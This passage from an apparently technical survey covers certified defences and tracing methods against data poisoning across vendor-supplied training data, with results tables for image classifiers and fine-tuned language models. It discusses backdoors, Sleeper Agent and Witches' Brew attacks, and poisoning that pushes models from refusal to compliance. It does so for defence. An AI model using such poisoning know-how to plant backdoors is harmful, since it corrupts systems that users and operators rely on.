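A run-off adds nothing when there are only two possible answers. It also counts votes from models that may be poor at telling the two finalists apart, which slightly lowered accuracy on clean data in some tests. But it needs no extra training. For CIFAR-10 split into 250 parts, Rezaei and colleagues trained the models for a run-off in about three hours on one graphics processor, while Finite Aggregation with d = 16 took about 47 hours.

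They also tested a version that trains several models on each part with different random seeds and averages their scores before the vote. The next table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each method classified correctly and certified, with k = 50. The 32-fold methods train 1,600 models.

| Method | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
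| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with a run-off, d = 32 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| 32 models per part with a run-off | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

The last row is the strongest result, but it should be read with some caution. With 16 models per part instead of 32, the figure for 20 changes was only 27.5%. On a dataset of traffic signs, going from 16 to 32 models raised the corresponding figure only from 58.0% to 58.4%. Even the best of these certificates cover only 20 changes to a dataset of 50,000 images.

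#### Looking inside the models

All of these methods assume that a single bad item can make a model give any answer the adversary wants. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many labels an adversary would have to flip to change each model's answer, then finds the smallest number of flips that changes the vote.

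With this knowledge, a few large parts can beat many small ones. On CIFAR-10, ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 flipped labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. On MNIST, 12 parts gave 356 and 1,200 parts gave 82. When each model sees very few items, one flip can often change it, so the calculation gives the same certificate as the worst-case assumption.

The same reasoning suggests a second way for the buyer to cover both kinds of corruption. Suppose the 20 vendor models vote 14 to 6 for "refuse", and changing any of the 14 "refuse" votes provably takes at least ten flipped labels. An adversary must change five of those votes to change the result, so the vote withstands 49 flipped labels scattered among the vendors. If two vendors are wholly corrupt, it still withstands 29. The buyer would not need to cut each delivery into parts of 200 items to get this protection.

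The method covers only flipped labels, not new questions or documents written by the adversary. Its calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, whose training has a simple mathematical description, and is approximate for real networks.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that a single model trained on all the data could have higher certified accuracy than a vote. On CIFAR-10, one such model kept some certified accuracy with up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. But one of the buyer's vendors supplies 5% of the labels, so a certificate of that size wouldn't cover all of that vendor's labels.

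### Votes among language models

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token affects the ones that follow. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the vote to text generation. All the models vote on the first token, add the winner to the text, and then vote on the next. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate of any token in it.

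Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, which guarantees that an adversary can't change the text at all, from validity, which guarantees that an adversary can't cause a particular harmful text. Validity is usually easier to certify. Suppose 12 of 20 models begin a reply with "Sorry", eight begin with "I" and none with "Sure". If ties never favour the attacker, changing three models is enough to make "I" win, but making "Sure" win takes eight.

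Ghitu and Wicker's experiment resembles the buyer's division by vendor. They split a public dataset of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model on each part. They did this with three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Any certificate against one changed item also covers one wholly corrupt part, because the proof allows for any vote from the model trained on a changed part.

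| Wholly corrupt parts out of 20 | First token certified, plain vote | First token certified, run-off | Average certified length, plain vote | Average certified length, run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86–95% of prompts | 100% | 5.8–6.3 tokens | 8.0–8.3 tokens |
| 3 | 66–83% | 99–100% | 2.6–3.5 tokens | 5.9–7.7 tokens |
| 9 | 10–46% | 42–62% | 0.3–0.5 tokens | 0.8–1.3 tokens |

The ranges cover the three models. The run-off helps more here than it did with images, probably because many different tokens can begin a reasonable reply, so a plain vote discards more of the information in the models' predictions. But even with only one corrupt part, the certified text is only a few words long. The 20 parts also came from one dataset, and real vendors may differ enough to split the votes further.

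Ghitu and Wicker used many more parts. They divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an adversary would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

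This is encouraging for a buyer that wants to train 1,000 models on 200 items each. A model that already has broad knowledge of language can learn something useful from 100 examples, whereas an image model trained from scratch does badly with 200. The certificates are large because the models nearly always agreed, including when they were wrong.

However, running the models takes a lot of computation. A single model took 0.3 seconds to produce one reply, while the 500 models run in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble up to six times faster, but lowered its accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

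The vote can also help when the certificate doesn't apply. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the whole preference dataset, far more than a vote among 20 models can certify against. For one model and target, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model trained on all the data, but only 5.7% of the time against the ensemble, possibly because each of the 20 models was trained on only a small part of the poison.

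The certificates cover only fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained weights, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could affect every vote. As of October 2026, this appears to be the only published method that certifies generated text against poisoned training data, and its tests used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Certificates for a single trained model

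Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify one model trained on the undivided data. They calculate a range for each parameter that must contain its final value, whatever the adversary does to up to n items.

Each parameter's range starts as just its initial value. At each training step, the method calculates the highest and lowest gradient that each item could produce for any parameters in the current ranges. It then assumes that n of the items in that step are poisoned in the way that would move each parameter furthest, and widens the ranges to match. If every model within the final ranges gives the same answer to an input, that answer is certified. To allow for items with arbitrary content, training must also clip the gradients to limit each item's effect.

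The ranges can be much wider than any real attack could make them. The method picks the n worst items separately for each parameter, although the same n items are unlikely to be the worst for all of them. It also allows for n poisoned items at every step, even if the whole dataset contains only n. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the ranges become too wide to be useful after a few training steps, especially with more than two possible answers. They also report that tests so far have used only small networks.

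These certificates are stated in terms of items, so to cover one corrupt vendor, the buyer would have to set n to 10,000. If each training step used 1,000 items, the calculation would then have to treat all of them as poisoned. The buyer could avoid this by drawing exactly 50 items from each vendor at every step. The certificate would then cover a vendor, but the ranges would have to allow for 5% bad data at every step.

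## Can a buyer choose units that match the corruption better?

The proofs for whole-source methods hold for any way of grouping items, as long as honest groups are independent samples of nearly the same distribution. A buyer could therefore treat each annotator, delivery lot, web domain or upstream dataset, instead of each vendor, as a source.

Suppose each of the 20 vendors has 100 annotators who produce 100 items each, and 12 vendors each have one annotator whose items are all bad. If vendors are the sources, 12 of the 20 (60%) contain bad items, so guarantees that require a clean majority don't apply. If the buyer knows which annotator produced each item, annotators can be the sources instead. Only 12 of 2,000 are then corrupt, so ε is 0.6%, n is 100, and the bounded-variance rate for a mean, √(ε/n), is about 0.008 standard deviations. Without that information, a two-level analysis that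 assumes only that up to 1% of each vendor's items are bad gives √α, or 0.1. As before, these rates omit constants and logarithms.

### What finer units cost

If one of the other eight vendors is wholly corrupt, its 100 annotators bring the corrupt total to 112 of 2,000, or 5.6%. The annotator-level error rises to about 0.024, while a vendor-level analysis of that vendor alone would give 0.0022.

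Comparing annotators instead of vendors makes small shifts harder to detect because each average covers fewer items. An honest vendor's average typically varies by about 0.01 standard deviations, and an annotator's by about 0.1. If a corrupt vendor shifts the work of all its annotators by 0.1 in the same direction, each annotator still looks normal, but the vendor's average is off by ten times the usual variation, which a comparison between vendors would reveal immediately.

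If b units are corrupt and there are 200,000 items in total, √(ε/n) equals √(b/200,000), or about 0.0022 × √b, whatever the size of the units. The best way to divide the data is therefore the one that leaves the fewest corrupt units, provided that they are well under half of the total. The table compares several choices.

| Unit | Number of units | Corrupt units with 12 bad annotators | Error | Corrupt units if one vendor is also wholly corrupt | Error |
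|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 20 | 12 | no guarantee | 13 | no guarantee |
| Lot of 1,000 items, each annotator in one lot | 200 | 12 | 0.008 | 22 | 0.010 |
| Lot of 1,000 items, each annotator in every lot | 200 | 120 | no guarantee | 130 | no guarantee |
| Annotator | 2,000 | 12 | 0.008 | 112 | 0.024 |
| Item | 200,000 | 1,200 | 0.077 | 11,200 | 0.24 |

Lots work well as units only if each annotator's items stay together. A buyer could ask for this in the contract, and the vendor would need to do little more than some scheduling.

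A buyer estimating a single quantity can also use both levels, taking a robust average of the annotators within each vendor and then a trimmed mean of the 20 vendor averages. One bad annotator in 100 shifts a vendor's average by about √(0.01/100) = 0.01 at most, and the corrupt vendor adds about 0.002. The total error of 0.012 is half that of the annotator-level analysis. Dividing the data by vendor and then by item improved the voting certificates for a similar reason.

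Finer units are also easier to fake. An annotator may need only an account, whereas a vendor needs a company and a contract. Some spammers that Scale AI caught came back using a VPN. One person with 50 accounts would look like 50 independent sources, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Web domains are easy to acquire too, since Carlini and colleagues found that expired ones can be bought cheaply. Even honest annotators at one vendor may not be independent, because they follow the same instructions.

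A buyer can treat each upstream dataset as a unit, even when several vendors include it. If six vendors include the same web collection with ten planted documents, the buyer then has one partly compromised source instead of six, and can discard that collection and keep everything else the vendors delivered.

### Weighting vendors by their distance from trusted data

With every choice of units so far, each unit is still either honest or corrupt. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, instead weight each source by how closely its data resemble a small trusted dataset. For a data buyer, that dataset could be a few hundred items that its own staff wrote or checked.

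Their method first measures each source's discrepancy d from the trusted set, the same largest gap in error rates that Konstantinov and colleagues later used to compare vendors with one another. It then chooses weights w that are not negative, sum to 1 and minimise

Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of items from source i. Finally, it trains a model on all the data, with each source's average loss multiplied by its weight.

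The first sum is small when most of the weight is on sources that resemble the trusted data. The second is small when the weight is spread over many items, which reduces sampling error. λ sets the balance between them. A very large λ gives the same result as merging all the data, and λ = 0 puts all the weight on the closest source. The buyer can choose λ by testing several values on the trusted data.

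For yes-or-no questions, the buyer can compute the discrepancy by training a single classifier on the trusted data plus the vendor's data with every label flipped. If the classifier does well on both parts, the original datasets must disagree, since its answers match the trusted labels and contradict the vendor's original ones. Konstantinov and Lampert did this approximately, using simple linear classifiers.

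#### How well the weighting worked

In one experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert predicted whether reviews of 957 Amazon products were positive. For each product, they used 100 of its reviews as the trusted set and 100 reviews from every other product as the untrusted sources. The weighted method was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 30.1% for the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for all the data merged. The gain is modest, and because nobody had tampered with the reviews, it mainly shows that the method can find relevant sources.

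The second experiment did include corruption. It used 37,322 photographs of animals and 85 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the animal is black. One group of 500 photographs was the trusted set, and 59 other groups of 500 were the sources. Konstantinov and Lampert tested six kinds of corruption on some of the sources, including shuffled labels and blurred images. With 85 attributes, this gave 510 comparisons for each number of corrupt sources, each averaged over 100 runs.

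The table shows in how many of the 510 comparisons the weighted method clearly beat merging all the data. A win is clear if the gap in average error was larger than the sum of the two methods' standard deviations.

| Corrupt sources out of 59 | All of their items bad | Half of their items bad | A fifth of their items bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 370 | 158 | 0 |
| 50 | 468 | 241 | 1 |
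| 55 | 479 | 223 | 2 |

When the corrupt sources were entirely corrupt, the method worked even if they were a large majority. With 55 of 59 sources corrupt, it still clearly beat training on the trusted data alone in 325 comparisons, because it could use the trusted data to find the four good sources. Methods based on medians, which rely on an honest majority, failed once most sources were corrupt.

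The weighted method's advantage over merging almost disappeared when only a fifth of a corrupt source's items were bad, perhaps partly because merging does little harm in that case. Even when a fifth of the items in each of the 59 sources were bad, the weighted method clearly beat using the trusted data alone 404 times out of 510, so partly corrupt data were still worth using.

#### Why rare poison escapes

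A vendor with ten poisoned items out of 10,000 has a bad share of 0.1%, 1/200 of the smallest share in these tests. Ten items can change any classifier's error rate on that delivery by at most 0.001, so they can't change the discrepancy by more than that either.

Suppose λ is 1, 19 of the 20 vendors have the same discrepancy, and the poison raises the twentieth's by the full 0.001. Minimising the formula then lowers that vendor's weight from 5% to about 3%. The vendor would lose all its weight only if its excess discrepancy reached about 0.0023. But one classifier's error rate can differ by about 0.005 between honest deliveries of this size by chance. With λ = 1, the method would therefore lower honest vendors' weights because of chance differences. A larger λ would avoid this, but would leave the poisoned vendor with almost its full 5% weight.

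### When less reliable data are worth using

Past audits may give a buyer a rough idea of how reliable each vendor is. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) studies how to use this information. In its model, each item has its own known probability of being corrupt, and the adversary may choose the corrupt items' values together after seeing the honest ones.

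When an item's value has a fixed maximum size, the best achievable squared error in the mean is of order

1/M(t) + t²,

minimised over t, where M(t) is the number of items with a corruption probability of at most t. The error is in units of the maximum size. The first term is sampling error, which falls as the buyer includes more items, and the second is the harm from corruption, which rises as the buyer accepts less reliable ones. An estimator that picks the best threshold t, discards every item above it and averages the rest does as well as any other method, up to a constant factor.

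Suppose the buyer has carefully audited one vendor and estimates a 0.1% chance that any of its items is bad. Using only that vendor's 10,000 items gives an error of about 0.01, nearly all of it sampling error. The table shows the effect of adding the 190,000 items from the other 19 vendors.

| Chance that an item from the other vendors is bad | Error using the audited vendor alone | Error using all 20 |
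|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A large amount of less reliable data helps only if its corruption rate is below about one over the square root of the number of cleaner items. This break-even rate is about 1% for a buyer with 10,000 cleaner items and 0.1% for a buyer with a million. Buyers should therefore become pickier about less reliable data as they accumulate clean data.

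Chaudhuri and colleagues also describe a smoother rule, in which an item's weight falls steadily as its corruption rate rises and reaches zero at a cutoff. Its guarantee is the same up to constants, but it did better in some of their preliminary tests on simulated data.

Discarding data may be the wrong choice when the buyer estimates many quantities at once. For normally distributed data with d dimensions, the proven upper and lower limits on squared error differ by a factor of √d, which is 100 when d is 10,000. Chaudhuri and colleagues leave the exact limit as an open problem. Earlier work shows that a small trusted dataset can make a very noisy one useful when the data has many dimensions, even though the threshold rule would discard it.

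Their model also assumes that items become corrupt independently, which isn't true when a whole vendor can be corrupt. If a vendor has a 5% chance of being wholly corrupt, each of its 10,000 items has a 5% chance of being bad, but they all go bad together. The method uses the vendor's name only to look up a corruption rate, so it doesn't gain the accuracy that whole-source methods get from comparing deliveries.

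The buyer only needs to know the rates within a constant factor, and Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that buyers can often estimate an upper bound from past performance. This is reasonable for sloppy work, which reviewers find regularly, but rare poison is harder to bound. To be 95% sure that fewer than 0.1% of a vendor's items are bad, the buyer would have to check about 3,000 random items and find nothing wrong. To be as sure about 0.001%, it would have to check about 300,000, more than the whole pool. In both cases, the reviewers must also be able to recognise a poisoned item.

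### When the buyer doesn't know how much is corrupt

Many robust methods need an upper limit on the corrupt share ε, and a cautious limit makes them less accurate. In *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) found a general way to remove the need for this limit in estimation problems.

The buyer runs the method with several guesses for ε, and each run gives an answer and a margin of error. Every guess at or above the true share gives an answer within its margin of the truth, so any two of these answers differ by at most the sum of their margins. The buyer starts with the largest guess and works down until an answer differs from an earlier one by more than that.

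Suppose the buyer is estimating the share of complaints with 20 vendors and uses the margin ε/√n.

| Guess for ε | Answer | Margin | Consistent with all larger guesses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60.00% | 0.40 points | – |
| 20% | 60.10% | 0.20 | yes |
| 10% | 60.05% | 0.10 | yes |
| 5% | 60.04% | 0.05 | yes |
| 2.5% | 60.30% | 0.025 | no |

The buyer would choose 60.04%. The last answer is 0.26 points from the one before it, but their margins add up to only 0.075, so 2.5% must be too low. Jain and colleagues proved that the error of the chosen answer is at most about three times what the buyer would have achieved by knowing ε exactly. A version that looks for a point inside all the overlapping margins reduces the factor to two, and no method of this kind can do better. Unlike the search in the two-level model of Aliakbarpour and colleagues, which needed clean samples, this search needs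 no trusted data.

The buyer still has to assume that the true share is below the method's breakdown point. If a common supplier has corrupted 12 of the 20 vendors, even the largest guess is too low, and the answers may agree with one another and still be wrong. The buyer must also be able to calculate the margin for each guess, which can be impossible when the variance of honest items is unknown. Suppose 90% of the items in a dataset are 0 and 10% are 21. The honest mean could be 2.1, or it could be 0 if an adversary planted every 21. The buyer could handle this case by knowing either the variance or the corrupt share, but has no way to decide without one of them.

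Jain and colleagues show by example that the approach cannot work in general when two settings are unknown. A buyer who faces both wholly corrupt vendors and stray bad items has two unknown shares, ε and α, so the approach isn't guaranteed to work in that case. Jain and colleagues also leave open whether it extends to gradient descent, the procedure that trains most models.

### Tracing a failure back to a vendor

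Some poison will get past every filter, and the buyer may find out only when the finished model does something strange. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) designed *UTrace* to identify the data supplier responsible. They designed it for organisations, such as hospitals, that use cryptographic protocols to train a model together without showing each other their data. The tracing method itself would also work for a buyer that can read its vendors' data.

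It has four steps:

1. During training, the system saves copies of the model at several points, along with a compressed version of each item's gradient.
2. After the deployed model makes a suspicious mistake, the system calculates the gradient for that mistake and compares its direction with every item's. An item scores highly if training on it pushed the model towards the mistake.
3. Each supplier's score is the average of its k highest-scoring items. In the main image tests, k was 32.
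4. The system ranks the suppliers and accuses those with scores above a threshold, which Rose and colleagues set so that ordinary mistakes would lead to a false accusation only 0.1% of the time.

The third step is meant for partly compromised suppliers. If ten of a vendor's 10,000 items are poisoned, averaging over all of them would hide their effect. If the average covers only the top 32 items, the ten poisoned ones could make up almost a third of it. A larger k would bring in more clean items, but values below 16 made the method weaker on these images.

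An older approach, unlearning, estimates how the model would behave without each supplier's data and attributes the mistake to the supplier whose removal corrects it. This fails when two suppliers hold the same poison, because removing either one leaves the other's copy in place. Rose and colleagues showed that even perfect unlearning has this problem. Vendors that resell the same upstream documents would cause it without colluding. A gradient comparison gives each copy the same score regardless of how many copies there are.

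#### One guilty supplier or several

Rose and colleagues tested both methods with ten suppliers, one to four of them guilty, and distributed the poisoned items at random among the guilty ones. The next table shows *UTrace*'s results on CIFAR-10 for four attacks. BadNets plants a visible trigger, and the subpopulation attack adds mislabelled images. The other two make small changes to images and leave the labels correct. The ranking score, mean average precision, is 1 when every guilty supplier ranks above every innocent one.

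| Attack | Guilty suppliers accused, one guilty | Guilty suppliers accused, four guilty | Ranking score, one guilty | Ranking score, four guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 95.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subpopulation | 72.2% | 24.0% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Sleeper Agent | 35.3% | 0.2% | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Spreading the poison across more suppliers made it much harder to accuse any of them with confidence, though *UTrace* made almost no false accusations in these tests. The guilty suppliers still tended to rank near the top. (The small rises in the ranking score don't mean the task got easier, since a random ranking also scores higher when more suppliers are guilty.) A buyer could use such a ranking to decide which suppliers to audit first, but for the stealthier attacks it would be weak grounds for ending a contract.

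Unlearning did better against Sleeper Agent, identifying 79% of guilty suppliers when there was one and 9% when there were four. Against the subpopulation attack, its rate fell from 92% to under 2%. In a test with eight guilty suppliers out of 20, *UTrace* identified at least 60% of them after a subpopulation attack, and unlearning identified none.

The method assumes that fewer than half of the suppliers are guilty. In the running example, 12 of 20 vendors have a bad annotator, so the buyer would have to score annotators instead, which Rose and colleagues did not test. They also tested only suppliers with a similar mix of images. If only one vendor supplies Welsh, its items will probably resemble any mistake in Welsh more closely than other vendors' items do, whether or not they caused it.

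Tracing needs a visible failure, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered. The tests used fairly small classifiers for images, film reviews and malware, not large language models. Rose and colleagues also point out that an attacker might design poison that works indirectly, by changing how a network represents its inputs, so that the poison's gradients don't resemble those of the final mistake.

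### The records a buyer would need

Every method here depends on records that link items to their sources. Some require only a vendor's name on an invoice, but others require much more.

| What the buyer wants to do | What the records must contain |
|---|---|
| Treat annotators as sources | A permanent identifier for the person behind each item, ideally the same at every vendor |
| Treat lots or projects as sources | The lot, the project and the version of the instructions |
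| Treat web domains or upstream datasets as sources | The web address, the date of the copy, the name and version of the dataset, and a hash of the content |
| Weight vendors by distance from trusted data | The vendor of each item, and a trusted set that no vendor has handled |
| Discard less reliable data | Past audit results for each vendor or annotator |
| Trace a failure after training | Which items went into which training run, with saved copies of the model |
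| Allow for common causes | The owners, subcontractors and shared software of each vendor |

Records can also be false. If the vendor assigns the annotator identifiers, a corrupt vendor can invent people. The invented annotators help it little if the buyer already counts all of that vendor's annotators as corrupt, but they can make an annotator-level analysis look safer than it is. A hash shows that a document hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but not that the document was sound then. Detailed worker records are also sensitive, as the lawsuits over the Mercor break-in illustrate, so a buyer may prefer identifiers that don't reveal names.

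Governments have begun to ask for some of this information. On 22 May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and foreign partners published guidance on securing the data used to train and run AI systems. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence firms, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guidance. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the agencies name three main risks (weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift) and recommend controls for four phases of an AI system's life. *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists ten recommendations and notes that the supply-chain risk covers both crowdsourced and curated datasets.

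The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published separate guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 that asks organisations to consider where their training data come from. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) expanded it the following March with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, warns that third-party datasets may already be compromised.

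According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the agencies want buyers to identify suppliers and subcontractors, ask about security controls, require an "AI bill of materials" (an inventory of what went into a system) or equivalent documents, and plan their response to supply chain incidents. Suggested contract terms include audit rights and a clear division of security responsibilities. Most of this would affect suppliers through contractual demands for documents and access.

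These requests match some kinds of corruption better than others. A list of subcontractors could show that 12 vendors depend on the same supplier, and an inventory of datasets could show that six vendors use the same web collection. But an inventory that lists a vendor's whole delivery as one dataset would not identify the annotator behind a bad item. To find the annotator, a buyer could use its audit rights or ask for worker identifiers in the contract. It could also have the work done on its own platform, as Mercor says many of its customers do, and log which account submitted each item.
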